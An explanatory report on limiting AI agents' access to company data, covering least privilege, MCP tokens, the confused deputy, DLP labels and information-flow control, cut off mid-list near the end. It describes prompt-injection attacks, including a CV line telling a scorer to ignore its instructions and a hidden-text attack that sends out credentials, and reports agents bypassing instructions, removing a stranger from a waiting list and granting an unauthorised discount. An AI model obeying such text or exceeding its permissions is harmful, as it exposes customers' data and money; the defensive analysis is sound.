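# How enterprises restrict AI agents' access to sensitive data, and which still do not

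## AI agents, sensitive data and the basic terms of access control

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, reading data and taking actions. A chatbot returns text for an employee to act on, while an agent is given a goal and connections to the company's systems, and works through steps such as looking up records, sending messages and changing entries. Most of these steps need company data, so the company must also decide what the agent may read and change. The rules and checks that set and enforce these limits are called access control.

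An online retailer might use an agent to handle refunds and connect it to the order records, the customer-service mailbox and the payment system. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the agent reads the e-mail, finds the order, checks the date against the return period, looks up the original charge, issues the refund and replies. Like a human clerk, the agent needs to see the customer's name, address, purchases and payments to do this job. In *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang name customer support as one of two particularly promising uses for agents. They describe tools that pull customer data and order history, and software that issues refunds.

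Headline figures don't clearly show how many large companies run agents like this. The US arm of KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, surveys executives every quarter, and its figure for AI agents rose from 53% in the second quarter of 2026 to 62% in the third. KPMG describes this figure in one passage as "deployment of AI agents" and in another as the share of organisations "building, testing, or deploying" them, which would include a company with one prototype and no users. It is therefore safer to treat 62% as an upper limit on the share of surveyed organisations with agents at work. KPMG's 25% for multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass work to one another, is similarly unclear, because KPMG says in one place that these organisations "have deployed" such systems and in another that they are "developing or deploying" them.

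In January 2026, Deloitte, another consulting firm, published a survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, 74% of whom expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. This is a forecast by people who all work directly on their organisations' AI programmes, and both firms sell advice on AI. Even so, the figures make it likely that agents are, or soon will be, common in large companies. Neither figure measures how many agents have access to live customer records.

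### Sensitive data

Sensitive data is data whose disclosure or alteration would harm people or the organisation. An agent that changes the bank details on a supplier's account without authorisation does damage even if it discloses no data. The *sensitive information* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written for US federal use, covers loss, misuse and unauthorised modification as well as unauthorised access, although most public discussion is about leaks.

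Sensitive data usually includes customer records, payment data, health data, personnel files and trade secrets, including source code. Passwords and access keys also count, since whoever holds them can get at the rest. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they feared leaks of proprietary data, customers' personal information and confidential business intelligence. Where a project involved salaries, personnel decisions or private messages, organisations redacted that material before the AI processed it.

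The refund agent is designed to handle customer and payment data. It will also receive data that nobody planned for, because customers choose what to put in their emails. For example, a customer who missed the return deadline may attach a hospital letter to explain why, which gives the agent a health record to read.

Data can become more sensitive when combined. An address and a list of purchases are each mildly sensitive, but together they can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for public comment on how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data an agent has aggregated, and whether the user who asked has any right to see the combined answer.

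In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national security and cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out the refund agent and much of the customer-support work that Schluntz and Zhang find promising. A company that still wants agents to do this work needs a way to limit their access.

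### From request to record

Five terms describe how a computer system decides whether to release a record. An identity is what uniquely describes a person or program in a given setting. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as a set of attributes. The refund agent's identity might be an entry in the company's directory with a name, an owner and a purpose. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is requesting access. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties an identity to such a proof. The broader sense suits agents better, and Fortune (2026), in an article on agents and payments, defines a credential as data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority. Authentication is the check on that evidence. Authorisation is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes automatically. A permission is the rule behind that decision,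 and it specifies which operations an identity may perform on which data.

In practice, an agent's request passes through a connector. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port because a developer builds one connection that many applications can use. According to the project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. The standard is clearly in wide use, though downloads don't show how many companies have adopted it. For permissions, MCP relies on OAuth, an older standard that lets a person authorise a program to act on an account without giving it the password.

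Stripe, a payments company, runs an MCP server through which agents can reach its customers' payment accounts. Suppose the retailer uses it. The request about the cracked kettle then goes roughly like this:

1. Before any work starts, an employee connects the agent to the payment account. A consent page opens, the employee chooses which accounts and permissions to grant, and the agent's software receives an access token. The token is the credential.
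2. The customer's e-mail arrives. The language model receives its text along with a list of available tools, and produces a request to look up the charge. The model has no direct line to the payment system. The software around it, the MCP client, sends the request and attaches the token.
3. The MCP server checks whether the token is valid, unexpired and meant for this server. This plays the part of authentication. If the token fails, the server returns error 401 and the request ends there.
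4. The server compares the permissions on the token with the operation in the request. This is authorisation. If the permissions are too narrow, the server should return error 403 with a list of what is missing, and the client can ask for a broader token.
5. The server fetches the charge and sends it back.
6. The client adds the record to the text that the model is working from, and the model selects the next step.

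The checks in steps 3 and 4 cover the token and the kind of operation, but not whether the agent needs this particular charge to help this particular customer. If the token permits reading charges, the agent can read every customer's charges as well as the kettle buyer's, unless someone has added a narrower rule, as the principle of least privilege would require. The checks may also be missing altogether, because authorisation is optional under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. Knowing that a company connects its agents through MCP is therefore not enough to tell what those agents can reach.

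It also matters whose identity the agent uses. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation describes two options. OAuth gives the agent delegated access, meaning that it acts on behalf of a person's account, and the session expires after 14 days unless that person reauthorises it. An agent key gives the agent what Stripe calls "independent, persistent access". The choice affects what an investigator can reconstruct afterwards. According to Fortune, when an agent makes a purchase, the retailer may recognise the company that provides the agent but be unable to tell which agent it was, and even perfectly matched records do not establish whether the user authorised that task. Standards for agent identity are still being developed. A paper by Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other things, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, and it drew more than 600 formal responses,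 according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

### Neither a program nor an employee

Companies have controlled access for software and for staff for decades, and many of the old rules carry over to AI agents. But an agent does not fit the assumptions behind either set of rules very well.

An ordinary refund program follows steps written by a programmer. It reads the order number, compares two dates, and pays or refuses the refund. Anyone who reads the code can list the records it will touch. Anthropic uses "workflow" for systems in which language models and tools follow predefined paths like this, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. Agents are useful because customers' problems vary, but their freedom to choose steps means that nobody can list the records they will touch in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner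 agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Whoever sets a refund agent's permissions therefore has to guess what it will need, and it is tempting to grant more access than necessary.

Agents also differ from ordinary software in that text can steer them. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the system does so. This works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no firm boundary between the operator's instructions and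 the candidate's data. Developers can make such attacks harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fully prevent them. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct use of the agent's tools. For the refund agent, that attacker could be anyone, because anyone can write to its mailbox.

Users can also manipulate an agent without hidden text, through ordinary conversation. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of AI customer service, recounts how a customer reportedly spent an hour talking a company's chatbot into ever larger discounts, until it produced a coupon code for 80% off. The chatbot had no authority to offer discounts. The ordering system rejected the code because it held no such code, and the owner cancelled the order and refunded the customer's deposit. The AWS authors advise companies to set security limits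 outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

The same paper suggests that managers treat an agent "like probation for a new hire", starting with human approval and widening its freedom as it proves reliable. This seems a sensible guide to pacing, but it leaves out much of the risk. A new clerk might process fifty refunds in a day, and a colleague would probably notice a run of strange ones. An agent can process far more before anybody looks, and the six agencies warn that such systems can outpace human monitoring. Most clerks also know that they could be dismissed or convicted for dishonesty, whereas an agent bears no liability. Responsibility for its mistakes therefore has to rest with the company or someone in it, and the agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who that is.

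### Reach, agreement and sight

What an agent can reach, who agreed to that access, and whether a person sees each use are three separate questions.

An agent connected to the retailer's Stripe account could have very wide access. The operations open to agents include listing all customers, charges and invoices, and creating refunds. An employee approves the access on a consent page, perhaps after an administrator has enabled it for the whole team. The employee does this before the agent has read any records, and may not review the request carefully.

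Whether a person reviews each use depends on the operation. Stripe marks creating a refund and sending money as needing human confirmation, but not listing customers or charges. MCP lets a server request confirmation by replying that it needs input; the client then repeats the request with the person's answer attached. Stripe leaves it to users to turn on the approval setting in their own software, which it recommends so that they can review requests before they run. A retailer could therefore truthfully say that a human approves every refund its agent makes, even if the agent reads the entire customer list without review.

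## Least privilege: giving an agent only the access its task needs

A refund agent with a token for the whole payment account can read every customer's charges, although each e-mail it answers concerns one customer. This violates the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Computer-security courses have continued to teach from the page that states it, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces that page in the lecture slides *Principles*.

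Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens investigations. If someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs could have been responsible.

Their wording leaves open how large a "job" is. If the refund agent's job is customer service, it may need any customer's records, since any customer may write in, but if its job is only to handle the cracked kettle, it needs one customer, one order and one charge for a few minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies favour the narrower reading in their May 2026 guidance, which advises organisations to limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, and to withdraw extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends.

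### Read-only access, roles and instructions

Read-only access is a looser limit than least privilege because it stops an agent from changing data without limiting how much it can read. A refund agent with read-only access to 2,000,000 customer records could leak all of them, far more than any refund requires, and still couldn't issue a refund. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server describe a tool as read-only or destructive, but the MCP project calls these descriptions hints. The permissions on the token still determine what the server should allow.

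A role bundles the permissions for a type of job, such as support clerk, and everyone who holds the role gets all of them. These permissions have to cover everything a clerk might handle in a year, so they are broader than any one ticket requires. Roles also tend to grow, because people add permissions for new duties and forget to remove the old ones. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an undated post by two of the institute's staff, lists broad role-based permissions among the old problems that agents are set to make worse. The six agencies recommend roles for agents, combined with the minimum scope for each approved task.

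An instruction in the prompt is a weaker limit than either. A developer can tell the model to open only the records of the customer who wrote the e-mail, but the model may not follow the instruction, and the payment system never receives it and so cannot enforce it. The agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The booking system had evidently let an agent working for one customer change another customer's place. A permission check in that system could have blocked the change however the user phrased the request, though a more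 careful request might also have helped.

Prohibitions in a prompt also go against another of the 1975 principles. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to start from no access and list what is permitted, rather than start from full access and list what is forbidden. Users soon complain about a missing permission because the program fails, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed because everything keeps working.

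### Whose access the agent uses

How far a company can narrow an agent's access depends partly on whose access the agent uses. The quickest option is for a developer to give the agent the same API key, a kind of password for software, that the retailer's website and reporting tools already use. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity. Any person or program with a copy can use it, typically for everything the service offers, and copies often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. After a leak, the payment system's log shows only that someone used the key, so the retailer may be unable to tell whether the agent, the website or a thief read the records. Cancelling the key would also cut off the website, which gives the retailer a reason to delay.

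Companies can also run an agent under the account of the person who deployed it, which is convenient. Suppose an operations manager sets up the refund agent on her laptop under her own login. The agent can then open the supplier contracts, the staff rota and her private messages while it reads e-mails from strangers, and the logs show her name for everything it does. NIST describes this arrangement as common and notes that many developers like to work locally. It warns that the arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action, and suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on the machine. A sandbox restricts what the agent can access, but if the agent still uses the manager's login, the logs will still show its actions as hers.

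If the agent instead uses access delegated by whoever is using it, it answers a clerk's question about an order using only records that the clerk may open. Someone who misuses one session gets at most that user's permissions, although a support clerk's permissions may cover every customer. The company can reduce this risk by delegating only part of the clerk's access. Delegation works less well when no suitable user is present. If the customer e-mails about the kettle at three in the morning, no clerk is there to delegate access, and the customer has no right to issue refunds.

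The refund agent therefore needs its own identity. The six agencies recommend a distinct identity for every agent, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry. The company should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and its systems should refuse any unregistered agent. The logs then show which agent acted, and the company can shut off that agent without disturbing other software.

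However, a separate identity does not by itself limit an agent's access. An agent with its own name and a permanent right to read every customer record exposes as many records as the shared key does. It may also keep that right longer than a person would, because no employee's departure prompts anyone to close its account. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the person or system operating it. It reports that many vendors are building products to support this.

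### The confused deputy

An agent with its own permissions still takes requests from people who lack them. This can cause a problem that Norm Hardy, a systems designer, described in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. He tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

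The operating system had applied its rules correctly, since the compiler was allowed to write in that directory. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The company had authorized it to record statistics, and the user had authorized it to write the debugging output. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file.

The refund agent is in much the same position. Suppose a customer writes that order 48213, which belongs to someone else, arrived damaged, and asks the agent to confirm the delivery address for the return. The customer could not open that order through the website, but the agent has permission to read every order. Because the agent's token is valid and the request is permitted, the order system returns the other person's address, and the agent sends it to the customer. The e-mail contains only a false claim and an ordinary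 question, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would probably miss it.

Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request. Some applications soon needed more than two, and Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. A user who wants the compiler to write to a file gives it a ticket for that file, instead of just typing the file's name. The user at Tymshare would have had no ticket for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, rather than the same rules stored in another form.

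The retailer can apply this idea by having ordinary software, outside the agent, verify who sent the e-mail, find that customer's order and give the agent a token that opens only that order. If the e-mail mentions another order, such as 48213, the agent cannot open it because it has no token for it. The retailer must also handle each customer's ticket in a separate session. An agent that handles two customers in one session holds two tokens, and one customer's e-mail could lead it to use the other's token.

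Connectors can have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxy servers that link MCP clients to another company's service. Such a proxy may use the same fixed ID with that service for all its clients. If the user's browser has a cookie recording an earlier consent to the proxy, a malicious client may be able to use it to obtain an authorisation code without the user's proper consent.

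### A narrow grant, step by step

A narrow grant for the kettle ticket could work as follows. The steps use the July 2026 version of MCP where it applies.

1. Before the agent handles any tickets, the company enters it in the registry with an owner, its own keys and a maximum set of permissions.
2. The e-mail arrives, and the ticket system matches it to a customer and an order. The agent's software then requests a token from the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires this request to identify the MCP server that the token is for. The software should also request only the scopes, or named permissions, that the operation needs.
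3. The authorisation server checks the request and issues a token that covers this order and its charge, and that expires after fifteen minutes.
4. The MCP server checks the token and its scopes each time a request arrives, which makes this a runtime check. Because each server must reject tokens issued for others, a thief who steals a token for the order system can't use it on the payroll system.
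5. The agent issues the refund and replies to the customer. The company revokes the token when the ticket closes, or the token expires.

The third step goes beyond what MCP requires, because a typical scope covers a kind of operation for every customer. The specification allows but does not require a server to work out the necessary scopes from the details of a request. A company that wants a limit for each customer has to add one. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that developers created to allow more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes. The limit can also be a rule in the MCP server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic donated MCP, the server enforces its own local policy as well as the token's scopes.

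Checking each request matters because circumstances change after a token is issued. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access to every object, and were sceptical of designs that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that grants broad access at start-up, after which its customer-support agent relies on stored permission decisions. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can therefore use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend that a central service verify identity and permission for each request.

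Some authorisation servers issue refresh tokens alongside short-lived access tokens. A refresh token lets software obtain new access tokens without going back to the user, so an agent that holds one has something close to standing access, renewed every fifteen minutes. Model Context Protocol lets the authorisation server withhold refresh tokens, and an agent that works on one ticket at a time has little need for them. Theft is a separate risk, because anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties the token to a cryptographic key so that a thief would need both.

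### What an hour of misuse can expose

Suppose the retailer has 2,000,000 customer records and its agent handles 50 tickets an hour. If the agent uses a shared account that can read every record, an attacker who controls it for an hour can copy up to 2,000,000 records. That requires copying about 556 records a second, which is plausible if the system allows bulk exports. If each ticket instead comes with a token for one customer's record, an hour of misuse exposes at most 50 records, or 40,000 times fewer. The attacker would then need more than four and a half years of continuous access to copy every record, even if every ticket came from a different customer.

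A rate limit on the shared account would also help. At ten records a second, an hour of misuse exposes at most 36,000 records. That is far fewer than 2,000,000 but still 720 times the figure for single-ticket tokens, and the attacker can choose which 36,000 customers to target.

The figure of 50 holds only if the attacker cannot open tickets in other customers' names, which is why software outside the agent has to match e-mails to customers. It also holds only if the attacker does not control the authorisation server, which can issue a token for any record, and the agent has no other route to the data. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability, or find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. If the old shared key is still in a configuration file that the agent can read, the exposure is 2,000,000 records again. A company that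 introduces narrow tokens therefore has to find and cancel the credentials they replace.

### When nobody can list the data beforehand

Refunds follow a pattern, so the retailer can work out what access each one requires. Other tasks are less predictable. Suppose the head of purchasing asks a research agent why customers have returned so many kitchen appliances this year. The cause might be a faulty part, a new courier or a misleading photograph on the website, so the agent might need delivery records, supplier contracts or complaint e-mails, depending on what it finds first. In their draft paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, but they don't offer an answer.

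One possible answer is to grant access in stages. The research agent could start with sales and returns for each product, without customers' names. If one kettle accounts for most of the increase, the agent could receive the contract with that kettle's supplier, and later the complaints about the kettle. Each grant can be fairly narrow because the previous stage has narrowed the question. The six agencies also recommend stages, but over the life of an agent. A company would expand the agent's access and autonomy as evaluations go well, and reduce them after failures. This is sensible, but although a good record on earlier tasks is evidence of reliability, it doesn't show that the current task requires the supplier contracts.

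The agent can also request more access during the task through step-up authorisation, the Model Context Protocol's procedure for replacing a token that grants too little access. Software acting for a user should normally attempt a step-up, while software acting on its own behalf may abandon the request instead. After a few failed attempts, the agent's software should treat the refusal as permanent.

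Step-up authorisation tends to let access accumulate, because the software is supposed to request all the scopes it requested before, plus the new ones. This prevents the agent from losing a permission it still needs. But by the end of a long investigation, the research agent might be able to read deliveries, contracts and complaints at once, even if it finished with the deliveries hours earlier. This conflicts with the agencies' advice to withdraw rights when each sub-task ends. A company could follow both the scope rule and the agencies' advice by ending the session after each stage and starting the next with a new, narrow token.

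Each request also needs a decision. Software can decide the easy ones by rule, for instance by allowing product totals and refusing payroll data. People have to judge the rest, usually knowing less about the investigation than the agent does, and NIST warns that frequent requests lead them to click "allow" by reflex.

A research agent may also pass parts of its work to other agents, and its permissions may go with them. Even a simple MCP deployment can involve many parties, and *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the authorisation relationships may span several systems and organisations. The six agencies advise companies to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and to record any authority that one agent passes to another and set it to expire. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification that NIST mentions, is meant to help ensure that authority shrinks as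 agents pass it on.

Least privilege can therefore still guide open-ended work, but it offers a weaker guarantee. The retailer can calculate the maximum exposure from a refund before the agent starts, but during the research task it knows only the exposure at each stage and learns the total at the end. It can set a limit in advance, for example by ruling out payroll and health data, if it accepts that some investigations will remain unfinished.

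### Official guidance

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance also recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing credentials only when the agent needs them and requiring agents to prove their identity again before every privileged call. The reasoning behind these measures is sound, and much of it predates AI. But the guidance illustrates the risks with invented scenarios and doesn't measure how much each control reduces them, so it is of limited help to a company that can afford only some of the controls.

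NIST's project on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues plan a practical guide based on an example system, which NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would build in its laboratories from commercially available technology. The project would initially cover agents inside enterprises, not external agents from untrusted sources. In November 2026 the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", although the centre had already published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the draft paper has "AI".)

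Companies don't need to wait for the finished guide. NIST's two staff members write that it is already possible to issue tightly scoped tokens, each restricted to one service. They regard shared credentials, static keys and excessive access as familiar problems with well-established good practices for addressing them. This seems right for the refund agent, because the retailer can describe what the agent needs for each ticket. It is less reassuring for the research agent, because someone still has to work out what the agent's permission should be before existing standards can carry it from one system to another.

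## Restrictions on the data itself and on where it may go

A token that opens a single order still lets the agent read everything in that order, and it does not control what the agent does with the contents. The retailer can reduce what the agent sees in each record by changing the data or the rules attached to it. Controlling where the contents go afterwards requires a different kind of check.

### Showing the agent less

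Databases can use row-level rules to limit which records a query returns and column-level rules to hide certain fields. Suppose the retailer's order table holds names, addresses, dates of birth, card numbers and purchases. The refund agent needs the purchase date, the price and a reference to the charge. A column rule can hide the date of birth and card number, and a row rule can restrict the agent to the order on the current ticket. The database applies both rules to every query the model writes, so if an injected instruction makes the agent request every order, the query still returns one row. As with single-order tokens, software outside the agent has to determine which order the ticket concerns.

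Masking replaces part of a value, such as all but the last four digits of a card number. Tokenisation, which is unrelated to access tokens, replaces the whole value with a random stand-in and keeps the original in a separate, guarded store. The refund agent can pass the stand-in to the payment system, which looks up the real card and refunds it, so the model never receives the card number. An attacker who takes over the agent gets a stand-in that is useless elsewhere, but could still ask the payment system to send refunds to that card.

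Both methods work best on fields with predictable contents. The hospital letter attached to a refund request is free text, and software that searches it for names and diagnoses will miss some. Even with the name removed, a postcode, a date of birth and a list of purchases may together identify one person.

A company can also keep sensitive data in a separate store. If payroll is in a database that the refund agent has no connection to or credentials for, no prompt can make the agent query it. The protection ends when someone exports the payroll to a spreadsheet in a shared folder the agent can read.

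Classification labels, such as "Confidential", are tags on files and e-mails that restrict nothing until other software acts on them. That software often includes data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which detect sensitive material and block certain uses of it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) explains how to set up such rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An administrator should check which usage rights the label grants and whether any DLP rule covers Copilot before telling the legal department that Copilot cannot read a "Highly Confidential" library. Citations, file titles and documents that users upload with their prompts can leak even when a rule is in force.

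Labels also need to be on the right files. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources. This protects the new file but does not stop Copilot from reading the sources. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a planned DLP control that would keep unlabelled files out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant if software has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that the control will arrive in January 2027.

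### Filtering before the model reads

A workplace assistant usually answers a question by searching the company's documents and giving the best-matching passages to a language model. Permission-aware search works in this order:

1. The employee's question arrives together with the employee's identity.
2. The search software finds matching passages and drops those from documents that the employee may not open.
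3. The model receives the remaining passages and writes the answer.

The alternative is to give the model every matching passage and instruct it to withhold what the employee isn't allowed to see. Suppose a warehouse worker asks whether to sign a two-year lease near the site, and the search finds a confidential plan to close it. A model given the plan may advise against the lease even if it doesn't mention the closure. The worker can also rephrase the question until the model reveals the plan, or an instruction planted in another document may cause the model to quote it. The plan's text may also end up in the conversation log or in a web search the model runs. If the search software removes the plan first, no wording of the question can extract it from the model.

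Filtering first depends on permissions being current and correct. Search software often works from an index, a stored copy of the documents' text and permissions. If the index updates its permissions overnight, a file that the personnel department restricts in the morning stays searchable all day. The filter also enforces any permissions that were set by mistake.

### Files that were open but hard to find

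Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only the company data they already have permission to view. But John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, because companies share sites with the whole workforce, create public links, and leave group access unreviewed for years. In the comic video that gives the article its title, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals, and its answer, drawn from a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", reveals that her job ends in February. If she had permission to open that file, a permission filter would not have stopped Copilot from using it, despite the warning in its name.

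Companies left files open to all staff by mistake before AI agents existed, but those files were hard to find. Keyword search helped only employees who knew what to look for. An agent may find such a file while working on something else, even if the employee doesn't know to look for it.

Michael Bargury, of the agent-security start-up Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, but agents do not get tired or frustrated. He said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury gave no count, and Zenity sells protection against this problem, so his remark doesn't establish how common it is. Microsoft has less reason to exaggerate, but also lists over-sharing among the most common risks companies face when introducing Copilot.

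*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, ran the survey. The figure combines short delays with cancellations and doesn't show how often data leaked. A company with these concerns can correct its permissions before switching the assistant on, or let it search only the sites that someone has reviewed.

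### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Correct labels and rules can still fail if the software does not enforce them. On 21 January 2026, customers first reported that Copilot Chat was summarising e-mails labelled confidential, despite DLP rules meant to prevent it, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

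Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement carried by GMX, that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the messages. By then it had sent a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes the same fault as bypassing those policies. The two accounts are compatible because nobody's permissions had changed and the customers' rules were still in their settings, but the software did not apply those rules in two folders.

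The harm was probably limited, because the summaries went to users who had written the messages themselves. TechRadar presumes, however, that Copilot also reached incoming mail quoted in the same threads. A company may still have legal or contractual reasons to keep such messages away from an AI system, and it could not have discovered the failure from its settings page. Bertram recommends asking Copilot the same question before and after a rule takes effect and comparing the answers. That test would have caught this fault only if it included a sent message or a draft, because the rule still worked on labelled messages in the inbox.

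### Permission to read and permission to send

All the controls so far limit what an agent can read, but an agent that is allowed to read a record can still send it to the wrong place. For example, a payroll agent needs permission to read salaries and send e-mail so that it can send people their payslips. Access control checks reading and sending separately, so it would let the agent e-mail the salary list to a supplier. Information-flow control tracks the data after the agent has read it and restricts where anything derived from it may go.

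This matters most when an outsider can influence the agent. The software developer Simon Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Through prompt injection, whoever writes the untrusted content may be able to direct the agent to send out the private data. The refund agent meets all three conditions because it can access order records, reads customers' e-mails and can reply to them.

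An agent with no access to private data cannot leak any, but an injected instruction could still make the refund agent pay out money. Private data is also easy to overlook. For example, a developer may not think of a workspace as a store of sensitive data. Willison cites an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in 2025. An online integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type that could make the tool collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by browsing to a malicious site.

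Removing untrusted text takes away the attacker's influence. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) reports that administrators can now stop Copilot from drawing on external e-mails, though the setting is off by default. A restriction like this would make the refund agent useless, because its job is to handle customers' e-mails. It also doesn't prevent accidental errors, because a model that reads only trusted text can still pick the wrong recipient.

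The outward channel is probably the hardest of the three to identify, because almost any web request can carry data. If an agent opens a web address that ends in a customer's card number, whoever runs that site can read the number in its logs. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, June 2026) describes a flaw that exposed authentication codes and sensitive e-mails through Microsoft's own search engine. Blocking only e-mail to outsiders would have left that route open. Data can also be over-shared with colleagues, which requires no outward channel.

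The combination doesn't guarantee a theft either, because the injected instruction has to work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*) ran 949 injected test cases on each of five models without special protection. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, since more adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model in a large earlier test. Willison's argument is therefore useful for spotting designs that an attacker could exploit, but not for estimating how often attacks will succeed.

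### How FIDES tracks information

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system at Microsoft called FIDES that attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines items *x* and *y*, the software works out the labels of the result:

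- The result is untrusted if either *x* or *y* is untrusted.
- Its permitted readers are those allowed to read both: readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Ordinary software outside the model checks the labels against a policy at runtime, before each tool call. An integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the action derives entirely from trusted data. A confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if every recipient may read it (*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)).

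The confidentiality rule would apply if a customer asked for the delivery address on order 48213, which belongs to someone else. If only support staff and the order's owner may read that address, the software blocks the agent's reply, even though the agent had permission to open the order.

The integrity rule is harder to live with. Once a model has read one untrusted e-mail, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and it can no longer take consequential actions. FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. With the kettle e-mail, the process would go roughly like this:

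1. The software stores the body of the e-mail in a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name but not its contents.
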